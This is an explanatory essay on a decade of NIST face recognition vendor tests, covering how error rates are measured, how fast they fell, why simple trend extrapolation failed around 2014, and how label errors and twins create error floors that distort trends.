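# What a decade of government face recognition benchmarks teaches about forecasting AI capability

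## What the NIST face recognition tests measure

Face recognition software compares photographs of faces and scores how alike they are. Police use it to identify people in crime scene photos, and border agencies use it to check travellers against their passports. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal laboratory for measurement science, has tested such software for more than two decades. Its results from 2013 to 2026 form one of the longest consistent records of any AI capability.

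Measured errors fell over most of that period. After five years of this, someone could have tried to forecast the next year's scores, or the mistakes that would occur at an airport gate or in a police department. A forecast of scores concerns the same kind of photos and the same rules for counting errors. A forecast of mistakes in use also has to allow for cameras, lighting, staff and how people behave in front of a lens. Analysts now make both kinds of forecast about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often by extending a curve of benchmark scores. Face recognition has a long enough history to check that sort of reasoning against what happened, starting with what the NIST tests measure.

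### From FERET to FRTE

Independent testing began because nobody could compare published results. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, an account of the first test programme, researchers before 1993 usually reported more than 95% correct recognition on collections of fewer than 50 people, and few used the same photos. The Department of Defense's counterdrug technology office paid for FERET, which ran from September 1993 to 1998 and cost more than $6.5 million. Its organisers gathered 14,126 images of 1,199 people and held evaluations in August 1994, March 1995 and September 1996. The gallery, the database of enrolled photos that a search runs against, held 316 people in the first evaluation and 817 in the second. In the last, each algorithm had to make about 12.6 million comparisons.

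The Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) followed in 2000, with further rounds in 2002, 2006, 2010 and 2013. Phillips, Grother and Micheals trace the rules of the 2002 round back to FERET in a handbook chapter on evaluation methods. The government supplied the test environment for the 2006 round and photos that no developer had seen, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*.

Testing rounds several years apart suited a field that progressed slowly. In February 2017 NIST began continuous testing of one-to-one verification (1:1), in which an algorithm compares two photos to decide whether they show the same person. In 2018 it ran a large round of tests of one-to-many search (1:N), in which an algorithm compares one photo against a gallery of N people, and that track later became continuous too. According to NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page the agency has since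 revised, each developer may make one submission per track every four months.

By 2023 the programme had added tasks that involve no recognition, such as estimating a person's age, and NIST split it in two. Biometric Update's *NIST splits FRVT into face biometrics and facial analysis evaluations* reports that 1:1 and 1:N accuracy went to the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Age estimation, photo quality and spoofing detection went to the Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE). Testing has paused at least once recently, in August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*. New entrants were appearing in the 1:1 results again by March 2026.

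### From a photo to a decision

In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026), lead author of NIST's 1:N reports, describes the software as a chain of steps. The software first finds the face in the photo and aligns it. A neural network then converts the aligned face into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network so that two photos of one person yield similar templates and photos of different people yield dissimilar ones. A comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system declares a match. The operator chooses the threshold, so the same algorithm can be stricter in one building than in another.

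Templates have no common format. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) found sizes from under 100 bytes to more than four kilobytes in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*. Scores have no common scale either, and Grother, Ngan and Watson warn in *NIST Symposium* that they are not probabilities or "percentage matches". Grother's talk includes an example with two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2024 Idemia algorithm gave the pair a score of 6803.72, and a 2025 Paravision algorithm gave it 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of different people score that high on each algorithm's scale. A 2014 NEC algorithm gave the pair 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score, but the match failed. About two in a thousand pairs of different people score at least that high on NEC's scale.

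Two things can go wrong in a 1:1 comparison, and each has its own rate at a threshold T:

- False match rate: FMR(T) = different-person comparisons scoring T or more ÷ all different-person comparisons
- False non-match rate: FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons scoring below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

The invented scores below show how the threshold trades one for the other.

| | Scores | T = 0.40 | T = 0.55 | T = 0.80 |
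|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pairs, same person | 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.52 | 0 missed | 1 missed | 2 missed |
| Five pairs, different people | 0.61, 0.47, 0.33, 0.25, 0.12 | 2 matched | 1 matched | 0 matched |
| FNMR | | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| FMR | | 40% | 20% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.80 removes both false matches but also rejects two of the five genuine ones. No threshold removes every error here, because one pair of strangers scores higher (0.61) than one pair of photos of the same person (0.52). Eliminating all the errors would require a better algorithm or better photos.

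An error rate on its own therefore means very little, because a vendor could halve its FNMR by lowering the threshold. To prevent this, NIST fixes the FMR and reports the resulting FNMR. The default FMR in the 1:1 test is now one in a million, according to Biometric Update. Estimating a rate that small takes millions of comparisons between different people, which is one reason the tests need so many photos.

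### What changes in a search

Searching a gallery multiplies the chances of a false match. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, count errors per search, where R is the number of top-ranked candidates that someone examines:

- False positive identification rate: FPIR(N, T) = searches for people absent from the gallery that return at least one candidate scoring T or more ÷ all searches for absent people
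- False negative identification rate: FNIR(N, R, T) = searches for enrolled people in which the right person falls outside the top R ranks or scores below T ÷ all searches for enrolled people

At a given threshold, larger galleries produce more false alarms. As a rough guide, if every comparison were independent and had a false match rate f, searching a gallery of N people for someone who isn't in it would produce at least one false positive with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. With f at one in a million, that probability is about 63% for a gallery of one million people and nearly 100% for 12 million. An operator who wants few false alarms from a large gallery therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a passport gate does, and will miss more of the people who are enrolled as a result.

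Two of NIST's choices about counting and reporting errors affect how its trends look. If the software crashes or finds no face in the photo, Grother and colleagues count the search as a miss, so an algorithm gains nothing by refusing hard photos. They also report miss rates rather than hit rates because, they argue, readers stop noticing differences once numbers reach the high nineties. A fall in the hit rate from 98.5% to 97%, for example, doubles the number of misses.

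R and T also correspond to two ways of using a search. In an investigation, the threshold is zero, so the system returns a list of the most similar faces, perhaps 50, however weak the resemblance, and a person reviews them. A detective with one crime scene photo has time to do this. An agency that receives tens of thousands of driving licence photos a day, and wants to catch people applying under a second name, can't review a list for every photo. It uses identification, in which the system returns only candidates that score above a high threshold. For most of these searches, the right result is an empty list.

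If the two best candidates in a search score 3.142 and 2.998, identification with a threshold of 3.0 returns only the first. If the person sought is the second, the search has failed, whereas in an investigation a reviewer would still have seen both faces. However, an investigation also returns a full set of candidates for a photo of someone who is not in the gallery, so the software's false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 100%, as Grother and colleagues pointed out in 2019. Avoiding a false match then depends entirely on the reviewer, and reviewers make mistakes too.

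The choice of mode can affect the error rate more than the choice of algorithm. In the 2018 tests, one Microsoft algorithm searched a gallery of 12 million people and failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. When the threshold was strict enough to limit false positives to one search in a thousand, the same algorithm missed the right person in 15.8% of searches of that gallery, about 35 times as many. In most of the extra misses, the right face ranked first but scored below the threshold.

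### Why the series suits the study of trends

Scores on most benchmarks become less comparable over time because developers train on the test photos, the photos change, or a company tunes its product during the test. NIST's design prevents most of this. NIST keeps its main photo collections private, so developers can't train or practise on them. (One set consists of pictures from the internet, so only the selection is secret.) Developers submit compiled software, which NIST runs as a black box through its own interface, without training or adjusting it. NIST publishes results under the developer's name, so readers can follow one company for years, as Grother does with Rank One Computing of Denver from 2017 to 2026.

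Exact repeats, in which new algorithms run on the same photos with the same metric as an earlier test, are the most useful tests for studying trends. In 2018 Grother and colleagues rebuilt the photo set from the 2013 round, which was 86% mugshots and 14% webcam images, and ran the new algorithms on it with the same gallery size of 1.6 million. The best algorithm now missed about a twentieth as many people. NIST had by then also assembled a larger mugshot set, on which the same algorithms had roughly twice the FNIR across most of the range. The old set was easier because someone had filtered it years earlier with a face detector, which removed many badly exposed photos. Comparing old scores on the old set with new scores on the new one would have understated the progress by a factor of about two.

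Entry is free and open to organisations anywhere. Biometric Update counted 814 algorithms submitted for 1:1 and 369 for 1:N by September 2022. Since autumn 2019, developers have had to show high accuracy in 1:1 before entering 1:N, and *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation* (Singal, 2026) reported a new minimum in October 2026. Such a rule raises the average score without any algorithm improving, so the best score each year is a safer guide to progress than the average.

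The best published score is the best only among developers who chose to enter. In 2018, several companies that claimed to do face recognition did not take part, nor did most academic groups, and only one university entered. The entrants also changed between the June and autumn phases of that year, when seven developers dropped out and nine joined. The true state of the art may have been ahead of the published one at any point, by an unknown margin.

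Developers submit prototypes from their research laboratories. A product may be older, or trimmed to run faster, and an agency may keep using it for years after the laboratory has moved to newer algorithms. Grother lists the use of legacy algorithms as a risk in its own right. Miss rates also varied widely between suppliers, ranging in 2018 from a few tenths of one percent to more than fifty percent on a given task. A curve through the best prototypes shows what a careful buyer could get, which may be far from what the typical user has.

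Testing sealed software also has drawbacks. Developers do not disclose their training data or methods, so the record shows when an improvement happened much better than it shows why. Developers can also see their scores, though not the test photos, so one who submits three times a year can keep whatever changes raised the last score. The four-month limit slows that kind of tuning but does not rule it out.

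### A laboratory test

People who evaluate biometric systems distinguish technology, scenario and operational tests, and Grother, Ngan and Watson explain what each is good for. A technology test runs algorithms on stored data. It is cheap, scales to millions of photos, and can be repeated exactly by anyone with the same data. A scenario test has volunteers use a whole system, including the camera, in a mock-up of the place where it will work. It shows how people and cameras interact, but time and cost limit it to hundreds of volunteers, and it can't be repeated exactly. An operational test measures a live system with its real users. It comes closest to measuring what people want to know, but the testers don't know which users are impostors and may never find out, so false matches are hard to count.

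The NIST face recognition series is a technology test. Its 1:N reports don't cover live systems such as automated border gates, or the people who review the matches. They also leave out what happens at the camera, which can change the error rate even when the algorithm stays the same. A camera that accepts every picture never fails to capture a face, but it lets through bad photos that raise the false non-match rate (FNMR). Checking photo quality and having the traveller try again lowers the FNMR, but replaces some of those errors with delays.

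Grother (2025), in *NIST's Face Recognition + Analysis Evaluations*, says that a face recognition search will succeed 100% of the time under certain conditions. The algorithm must be recent and among the leading ones. The gallery must contain a photo of the person that is not too old, and nobody may have manipulated the image. The photo must also fall within the capture envelope, the range of pose, lighting, resolution and other conditions in which an algorithm can be expected to work. Even then, twins, deliberate attacks and differences between demographic groups remain as caveats. NIST can check most of these conditions before it runs a test, but a police force or an airport has to use the photos it gets. In April 2025, Grother still listed a guideline for connecting laboratory tests with deployed ones as a planned publication.

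## How fast the errors fell, and where the trend broke

In 2018, NIST repeated its 2013 search test, with 1.6 million people in the gallery. The best algorithm of October 2013, from the Japanese company NEC, had failed to rank the right person first in 4.1% of searches. The best algorithm of June 2018, from Microsoft, failed in 0.23%.

Grother and colleagues also give the counts behind those percentages. In about 50,000 searches for people who were in the gallery, the NEC algorithm missed 2,043, and Microsoft's newer software found 1,929 of those. The remaining 114 are 0.23% of 50,000, which is Microsoft's whole miss rate, so the new software apparently missed almost nobody whom the old software had found. Chance can't explain much of the fall. It would move a count of 114 by about 21 in either direction (a 95% range), which puts the miss rate between 0.19% and 0.27%.

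Earlier progress had been much slower. Between February 2010 and October 2013, NEC cut its misses by about 30%. Neurotechnology, Cognitec and Morpho, which also entered both rounds, cut theirs by about 10%.

### Extending the old trend

Suppose someone in 2014 had wanted to forecast the 2018 result from these figures. A simple way is to assume that the error rate falls by the same proportion every month. The halving time H then follows from any two error rates, E₀ and E₁, measured t months apart:

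H = t × ln 2 ÷ ln(E₀ ÷ E₁)

NEC's miss rate fell by about 30% in 44 months, which gives a halving time of about 85 months. At that pace, the miss rate would have fallen from 4.1% in October 2013 to 2.6% in June 2018. The actual figure was 0.23%, less than a tenth of that. At the old pace, the best algorithm would have reached 0.23% in about 2043.

The forecast is still far too high under other readings of the same history. Counting 2010 to 2013 as three years shortens the halving time to 70 months and lowers the forecast to 2.4%, which is ten times too high. In a news release, NIST (2018) put the 2010 failure rate at 5%, which implies an even slower decline and a forecast of 3.2%.

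This calculation uses only the 2010 and 2013 rounds. A curve through two points fits perfectly whatever happened in between, so the forecaster could not tell how much the pace usually varied.

### The pace depended on the measure

NIST counted misses in the same searches at other ranks and thresholds as well as at first place, and the best result on each measure improved at a different speed. The rates below come from Grother and colleagues, and the halving times follow from the formula above. Because the published rates are rounded, the halving times could be off by up to a month.

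| What counts as a miss | Best, October 2013 | Best, June 2018 | Reduction | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right person outside the top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold | 13 months |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold | 13.5 months |
| Score below threshold, FPIR 0.1 | 4.8% | 0.4% | 12-fold | 15.5 months |
| Score below threshold, FPIR 0.01 | 6.3% | 0.7% | 9-fold | 17.5 months |
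| Score below threshold, FPIR 0.001 | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold | 21.5 months |

Misses fell more slowly at settings that allowed fewer false alarms. For the same industry over the same period, the halving time was 13.5 months at one setting and 21.5 months at a stricter one. Over another five years, the faster rate would cut misses 22-fold and the slower rate 7-fold. The faster rate would matter to a police force whose detectives review candidate lists, and the slower rate to a licensing office that searches for duplicate applications.

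Part of the reason may be that developers were aiming to rank the right person first. By 2018, algorithms from about 28 developers beat NEC's 2013 result on that measure, but only about 19 developers had algorithms that beat NEC's result at strict thresholds. Grother and colleagues suggest that this may be because most published research reports the top-rank score.

The photos also held back the strict-threshold score. Some people appear in the 2013 set under two identities. When an algorithm correctly matches two such photos, the match counts as a false alarm, and NIST must raise the threshold to stay within the permitted rate. The higher threshold rejects genuine matches elsewhere. Twins and close relatives have a similar effect, although those false alarms are real. The true gap between the two halving times was therefore probably smaller than in the table, but nobody has measured by how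 much.

### From designed features to learned ones

Until about 2013, engineers decided which properties of a face the software should measure. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) traces several generations of these methods. Eigenfaces, from the early 1990s, described each face as a weighted mixture of standard face-like images. Local binary patterns later recorded small-scale texture by comparing each pixel with its neighbours. Methods like these worked well when two photos had similar lighting and pose. When the head turned or the light changed, measurements of the same person could differ more than measurements of two different people.

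A deep convolutional network learns what to measure from examples. It slides small filters across the image, feeds the results into further layers of filters, and finally produces the template. Training adjusts the filters until templates of the same person lie close together. FaceNet, an early system from Google, did this with photos in threes: a photo a, another photo p of the same person, and a photo n of someone else. If d is the distance between two templates and m is a fixed margin, training pushes the network towards

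d(a, p) + m < d(a, n)

Suppose p shows the person in a ten years older and in poor light, while n shows a stranger in the same light and pose as a. The network can satisfy the condition only by giving little weight to age and lighting, and more to the features of a face that stay constant. After many millions of such comparisons, it does this well even for people who were not in its training data.

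Training a neural network to recognize faces takes a lot of photos. DeepFace, a system that Facebook researchers published in 2014, learned from 4 million photos of 4,000 people, according to Kim and colleagues. Grother and colleagues estimate that developers later trained on photos of around ten million people.

Grother and colleagues attribute the recovered searches to software that could now cope with poor photos and ageing, as this account would predict. A few algorithms could even match a side view to a gallery of frontal photos, an ability researchers had long wanted. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), they did so almost as accurately as the best software of about 2010 had matched one frontal photo to another.

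NIST's explanation that convolutional networks caused the fall in errors rests on conversations with developers and on the timing. Still, the agency's news release noted that all the top performers in 2018 used these networks, and nobody has offered a serious rival explanation. It is harder to say how much of the gain came from the design of the networks and how much from larger photo collections or faster computers, because all three arrived together. The difference would have mattered to someone forecasting the next few years. Gains from larger photo collections might slow once companies had gathered all the photos they could, while gains from better designs would depend on new ideas, which are harder to count.

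### What a forecaster could have known in 2014

The methods that broke the trend were already public. In 2012 a convolutional network called AlexNet won by a wide margin in ImageNet, a competition in which software sorts photos of objects into categories. Speech recognition was going through a similar change at about the same time. NIST published its 2013 search results in spring 2014, and "DeepFace: Closing the Gap to Human-Level Performance in Face Verification" appeared that summer. Someone who read both could have noticed that NIST's newest results described the previous generation of software.

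There were reasons to hesitate, though. DeepFace and its successors became known for their results on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of photos of well-known people. The algorithms had to decide whether two photos showed the same person, and researchers usually scored them at a threshold where false matches and false non-matches were about equally common. Grother and colleagues call this an easy task because it tolerates a very high false match rate. An algorithm that wrongly matches 1% of pairs of strangers would do well on a small public test, but in a gallery of 1.6 million people it would match each person searched with about 16,000 strangers.

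The photos also differed. The early networks learned from many pictures of relatively few people, and most research aimed to handle the varied poses, lighting and expressions in press and social media photos. A police gallery holds one or two mugshots each of millions of people. MegaFace, a larger and later public test, involved searching a gallery, but its main score was again how often the right person came first, and every search was for someone in the gallery. None of the public tests covered searches with a strict limit on false alarms, where progress turned out to be slowest.

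A careful forecaster in mid-2014 could have known that the old trend was unreliable and that errors were more likely to fall faster than slower, but not by how much. The 2018 miss rate might have been near 2.6% if the new methods failed to carry over to mugshots, and lower if they succeeded. Nothing published by mid-2014 could have shown whether that lower figure would be 1% or 0.2%, so a reasonable range would have spanned a factor of ten. A year earlier, before DeepFace, the case for a faster fall would have rested on results from pictures of dogs and furniture, and fewer people would have accepted it.

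All of this evidence came from outside the NIST series. Even careful analysis of the 2010 and 2013 results alone would have given a forecaster no sign that the methods behind them were about to become obsolete.

### Four years without a measurement

NIST ran no large mugshot search test between October 2013 and February 2018, so the record has results from before and after the change but none from during it. In those years NIST published studies of other topics, including age estimation, gender classification and faces in video, and it began continuous 1:1 testing in 2017.

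Very different histories fit those two points. Errors may have halved every 13.5 months throughout. Or the old pace may have continued for two more years, until October 2015, after which errors would have had to halve about every eight months to reach 0.23% on time. A test in October 2015 could have distinguished the two, since the best miss rate would have been about 1.2% in the first case and 3.4% in the second. Without such a test, the halving time of 13.5 months is only an average, and errors may not have fallen at that rate in any year.

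The limited evidence suggests that errors were falling especially fast at the end. In 2017 the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a Face Recognition Prize Challenge, in which algorithms searched for faces cropped from surveillance video in galleries of up to 691,282 people. The best entries failed to rank the right person first in 3.1% of searches and missed 13.3% at an FPIR of 0.01. When NIST used the same data again in 2018, Microsoft's June algorithm had error rates of 1.5% and 5.5%. Both rates had more than halved within about a year, on much harder pictures than mugshots.

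Error rates on mugshots fell even faster during 2018. On NIST's newer and larger set, with 1.6 million people in the gallery, the best top-rank miss rate fell from 0.56% in February to 0.31% in June, a pace of halving every five months. Most developers roughly halved their errors between the two rounds, and Neurotechnology cut its errors to a fifth of their February level.

Some of that burst may have come from the test starting up again. Developers received technical feedback after each phase, and Grother and colleagues expected those who had entered only once to improve after seeing their first results. After four years without this kind of test, a company might not have known that its software handled webcam pictures badly or was tuned for the wrong threshold. Such problems are quick to fix once known. The fixes give customers a real improvement, but it happens only once, so a trend line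 through it will be too steep.

The gap also affected buyers. An agency choosing software in 2016 based on NIST's latest large search test would have relied on results for algorithms from October 2013. When the new results came out, NIST advised users to check whether their installed software predated the change and to ask suppliers for newer versions.

### One company's curve and the best score

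One company's results in NIST's tests can be a very misleading guide to how the state of the art is changing. The next table shows what happened in the four months after June 2018, using a gallery of 12 million people with one photo each. The company figures are NIST's.

| | Not ranked first, June 2018 | Not ranked first, October 2018 | Missed at FPIR 0.001, June 2018 | Missed at FPIR 0.001, October 2018 |
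|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 3.20% | 0.31% | 20.0% | 5.8% |
| Microsoft | 0.45% | 0.52% | 15.8% | 15.6% |
| Yitu | 0.55% | 0.55% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Best of any developer | 0.45% | 0.31% | 10.7% | 5.8% |

NEC cut its top-rank misses to a tenth of their earlier level. Microsoft got slightly worse, and Yitu, a Chinese company, stayed the same. The lowest error rate from any developer fell by about a third. Someone who followed only one of these companies would have judged the rate of progress very differently depending on which one they followed.

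NEC's algorithms were broadly the most accurate in 2010 and 2013. On the repeat of the 2013 test, its best June 2018 entry had a miss rate of 1.4%, a third of its 2013 rate but six times Microsoft's. Someone tracking only NEC would have estimated that errors halved every 36 months between 2013 and 2018, nearly three times the halving time for the best score, and would then have seen a tenfold improvement within four months. Part of that improvement came from using a slower algorithm. The June entry prepared templates much faster than the October one, so NEC may have been able to build something more accurate in June and decided not to submit it.

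Rank One Computing, which Grother presents as an example of broad and lasting gains, is a clearer case of catching up. Its two algorithms of February 2018 missed 4.3% and 3.2% on the repeated 2013 test, about level with NEC's result from more than four years earlier. Microsoft's algorithms of the same month missed about 0.3%. Rank One therefore started with errors roughly ten times the leader's and could cut them a long way using methods that others had already shown to work, an option the leader didn't have.

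Rank One's customers can use the company's own curve to see what an upgrade would bring. The best score is a better guide for forecasting what the technology can do, although it also changes when strong developers enter or leave the test.

### From 2018 to 2026

By 2019 NIST was describing error rates as two orders of magnitude lower than in 2010. The published figures show a smaller drop, about 38-fold, from 5% to 0.13%. The 0.13% is the best top-rank miss rate with 12 million people, after NIST discounted unusable photos and wrong labels. It comes from harder photos and a larger gallery than the 5%, so a like-for-like comparison would show a larger drop, and a hundredfold one is plausible.

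After 2018 the strict-threshold score is more informative because it still had a long way to fall. With 12 million people in the gallery and an FPIR of 0.001, the best algorithm missed 10.7% in June 2018 and 5.8% in October 2018. In a March 2021 update, Grother and colleagues reported that the two best algorithms, from SenseTime and NEC, missed between 3% and 5%.

A simple extrapolation would have predicted the 2021 result fairly well. Between the 2013 and 2018 tests, the error rate for this kind of search halved every 21.5 months. At that pace, the June 2018 result implies 3.7% for March 2021, and the October 2018 result implies 2.3%. The best actual result was around 3%. The same method had been wrong by a factor of ten in the previous period. It worked this time because the industry had already changed to neural networks by 2018 and was still using them in 2021.

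A forecaster who trusted only the most recent data would have done much worse. Between June and October 2018, the lowest miss rate at this threshold halved in about four and a half months. Extending that pace to March 2021 predicts a miss rate of 0.07%, about forty times too low. This forecast would have repeated the 2014 mistake of assuming that the recent pace would continue, though progress had been slow then and was fast in 2018.

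The 2021 figures slightly overstate progress since 2018 because the test photos changed. In March 2020 NIST removed pictures that did not belong in a test of frontal photos, such as side views, tattoos of faces and faces on T-shirts. This lowered the miss rates of all algorithms. NEC's leading algorithm, submitted in October 2018, was the same software in both reports. Its miss rate was 5.8% before the clean-up and no more than 5% in the 2021 update, so at least an eighth of its misses disappeared without any improvement to the algorithm.

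The number of photos per person can also obscure the trend. In February 2020, Grother and colleagues reported miss rates between 4% and 7% for the two best algorithms at the same FPIR. That test's gallery held 26.1 million photos of the 12 million people, so its results belong to a different series from those of 2018 and 2021, even though they seem to fit between them.

The top-rank score had less room to improve. NIST's summaries in 2019, 2020 and 2021 all described the best miss rate as approaching 0.1%. More recent figures are hard to compare with these. Kim and colleagues cite a state-of-the-art miss rate of 0.13% in a gallery of 12.4 million, but that is for searching border photos against visa photos, which is a different task from matching mugshots, so it doesn't show that progress stopped in 2019. From about 2022 the best published scores improved more slowly, and by then it was getting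 hard to tell how much of the remaining error came from the algorithms.

The pair of John Lennon photographs in Grother's June 2026 talk illustrates the improvement. To accept the pair, NEC's 2014 algorithm would have had to allow at least 4,000 times as many false matches as the recent algorithms that match it. A Cogent algorithm from the same year did far worse. It gave the pair a score that 48% of strangers' pairs would equal or beat, which is essentially no evidence that the photographs show the same man. One pair proves little, but this one is an example of the kind of search that made up the 2,043 misses in the 2013 test and that later software got right.

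Grother also tested recent software by placing a 2004 portrait of himself in a gallery with 12 million other people. Algorithms from about 2023 could find it from photos with sunglasses, heavy shadow or the head turned 60 degrees. In the 2026 demonstration, algorithms could find it from a full profile. The two demonstrations used different photos, so they don't measure the progress between those years. The software still had trouble with a few pictures in 2026. Algorithms ranked the portrait outside the top 50, or ranked it first with only a weak score, and in one case only a single Chinese algorithm found it, in fifteenth place. Grother lists very poor photos, long gaps in time, children and injuries as the remaining causes of errors.

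## Saturation: when a test stops showing progress

By 2025 the best scores for comparing two mugshots had barely changed in three years. Klare (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, used NIST's public 1:1 results to compare the ten best algorithms less than three years old with the ten best older ones. The newer group's improvement depended on the photos. The halving times below are based on an approximate gap of three years between the two groups.

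| Photos compared | Fall in errors | Implied halving time |
|---|---|---|
| Two mugshots | Almost none | None measurable |
| Border photo and kiosk photo | About 1.3-fold | About 95 months |
| Visa photo and border photo | About 1.5-fold | About 62 months |
| Faces turned more than 45 degrees | Over 3-fold | Under 23 months |

Klare works for Rank One Computing, which enters the test and sells to the people who read the results, but anyone can repeat the comparison from the same tables. A strong developer that stopped submitting before 2022 would count only in the older group and make progress look slower than it was. Klare said at the previous meeting of the same conference that errors were still falling exponentially, but in 2025 dated the exponential fall to 2017–2022 and called the decline since 2023 linear.

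A flat curve like the one for mugshots can have several causes. Some of the test's identity labels may be wrong, so that even a perfect algorithm would appear to make errors. Some pairs of people may look too alike for any algorithm to tell apart. The threshold may be so lenient that good and excellent algorithms get nearly the same score. Or developers may have stopped making much progress.

### Wrong labels and the error floor

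In 2018, Grother and colleagues looked at 600 mugshot searches in which at least one of two leading algorithms had failed to put the right person in the top 50. In about 15% of the searches, the two photos that were supposed to match clearly showed different people. Another 30% included a picture of a tattoo of a face, filed as a portrait. No software could get these right. Most of the rest involved side views or very poor pictures, and some algorithms did match photos like those.

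The 600 misses came from 154,549 searches, a rate of 0.39%. Of the misses, 45% were impossible cases, which gives an error floor of about 0.18%. In a gallery of 640,000 people, the best algorithm left the correct person out of its top 50 candidates in 0.18% of searches, the same as the floor. Its true error rate was therefore close to zero, and the test could not have shown further improvement on that measure.

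An error floor distorts a trend long before scores reach it. If E is the true error rate and L is the share of searches with labels that no algorithm could match, the measured error is roughly E + L. If both start at 0.10% and developers then halve the true error three times, it falls to an eighth of its starting value, but the measured error falls only from 0.20% to about 0.11%.

| | True error | Label error | Measured error | Fall in measured error |
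|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.20% | |
| First halving | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.15% | 25% |
| Second halving | 0.025% | 0.10% | 0.125% | 17% |
| Third halving | 0.0125% | 0.10% | 0.1125% | 10% |

Each improvement halves the software's own error, but the first lowers the measured error by only a quarter and the third by only a tenth. Anyone plotting the measured error would think that progress was running out.

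Similarly, the best top-rank miss rate fell from 0.45% to 0.31% between June and October 2018, a drop of about a third. Subtracting the floor of 0.18% from these published rates leaves 0.27% and 0.13%, so the true error more than halved.

NIST removed the tattoos and side views from the set in March 2020. The wrongly labelled pairs were a smaller problem, affecting about 0.06% of searches. In February 2023 an Idemia algorithm reached 99.88% accuracy in the test with 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Its miss rate of 0.12% is barely below the 0.13% of 2018, but the 2018 figure excludes the label errors and the 2023 figure probably includes them. If so, the algorithm's own error was only about 0.06%, roughly half the 2018 rate. Removing the side views would account for part of that drop, but the real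 gain was probably still larger than the published figures suggest.

### Where the error curve hits a wall

The newer mugshots, like the 2013 set, also have labeling errors in the other direction, with some people included under two identities. In a 2025 talk, Grother showed that the miss rate in mugshot searches rises as the threshold gets stricter, and said that the curve "hits a wall". For the two most accurate algorithms in the March 2021 update by Grother and colleagues, misses rose slowly until the threshold allowed a false positive in about one search in 400, then rose steeply. Cutting false positives further meant setting the threshold above the highest-scoring pairs of photos labeled as different people, and those pairs scored as high as many genuine matches.

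In 2018, NIST staff reviewed 330 of these high-scoring pairs for each of two algorithms, at an FPIR of 0.001. They concluded that both photos showed the same person in 46% of the pairs, so the algorithm was right and the label was wrong. About 20% were definitely different people who looked alike. In another 33%, the reviewers couldn't tell whether the photos showed one person, twins or two similar strangers. Grother and colleagues concluded that the true FPIR was about half the stated one.

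By 2021 they were less sure that anyone could make these judgments. They collected the 1,000 highest-scoring pairs from each of three algorithms, 1,839 different pairs in all, and decided that reviewers could not reliably tell twins, lookalikes and duplicate identities apart. They removed only 57 pairs with obvious faults. In twelve of these, the same photo appeared under two identities. In six, the software had detected Bob Marley's or Che Guevara's face on a T-shirt instead of the wearer's face. The other 1,782 pairs still count as false positives if they score above the threshold, even if both photos show the same person.

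Klare asks whether the algorithms or the humans are wrong when all the best algorithms give the same "wrong" answer. Their agreement can't settle this, because they would also all mistake one identical twin for the other. Better evidence would have to come from outside the photos, for example from fingerprints taken at the same arrests.

### Twins

Grother and colleagues tested face recognition on twins in 2018 by enrolling one of each pair in a gallery of about 640,000 people and searching for the other. With identical twins, five leading algorithms put the wrong twin first in at least 99% of searches. With fraternal twins, they did so in 64% to 68% of searches, and many of the pairs the algorithms told apart were a brother and a sister.

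*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 9a*, by Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2022), is a larger study based on 5,938 photos of 698 pairs of twins. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it would wrongly match one in 10,000 pairs of strangers of the same sex. The table gives the range for five algorithms that did well on mugshots.

| Pairs compared | False match rate |
|---|---|
| Same-sex strangers | 0.01% |
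| Fraternal twins of different sex | 3–16% |
| Fraternal twins of the same sex | 78–85% |
| Identical twins | 99.5–99.6% |

Algorithms that were more accurate on mugshots were no better at telling same-sex twins apart. A few others seemed to distinguish twins, but they also failed to match two photos of the same twin. Raising the match threshold far enough to separate twins would make the software reject too many genuine matches to be usable.

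Even a small number of twins could account for all the false positives allowed at a strict threshold. Twins make up about 3% of recent US births and a smaller share of today's adults. NIST searches the mugshot gallery for 331,201 people who are not in it. If 2% of them were twins, and one in twenty of those twins had a same-sex twin in the gallery, about 330 searches would almost certainly produce a false match. That is the total number of false positives allowed at an FPIR of 0.001.

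Nobody knows how much of the wall comes from twins. In April 2025 Grother still listed them as a possible explanation, and suggested redrawing the curve with gallery and search photos from different dates. In June 2026 Grother named duplicate identities and close relatives as causes, but did not say how much each contributed.

Calling identical twins undecidable may also overstate the problem. Hanaoka and colleagues point to an algorithm, patented in 2004, that told twins apart by their skin texture. It needed about 120 pixels between the eyes, which an ordinary passport-style portrait can provide. Many neural networks lose that detail because they shrink the photo before analysing it to save time. The FBI and West Virginia University are still testing algorithms on identical twins, according to Identity Week's *FBI evaluates next gen AI biometrics through long term twins research*. Klare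 doubts that algorithms will ever solve the problem and would rather record in the database that a person has a twin.

When forecasting how software will perform at an airport, it makes sense to subtract errors caused by wrong labels in NIST's collection, because they have no bearing on performance there. Errors caused by twins should stay in the count, because the software will confuse twins at the airport too.

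### A threshold that is too lenient

Klare suspects that the 1:1 mugshot test has become too easy at the usual false match rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million. The ten best algorithms score almost the same on it. The scores of the ten best differ much more in NIST's 1:N mugshot tests, where Klare reports that errors were still falling.

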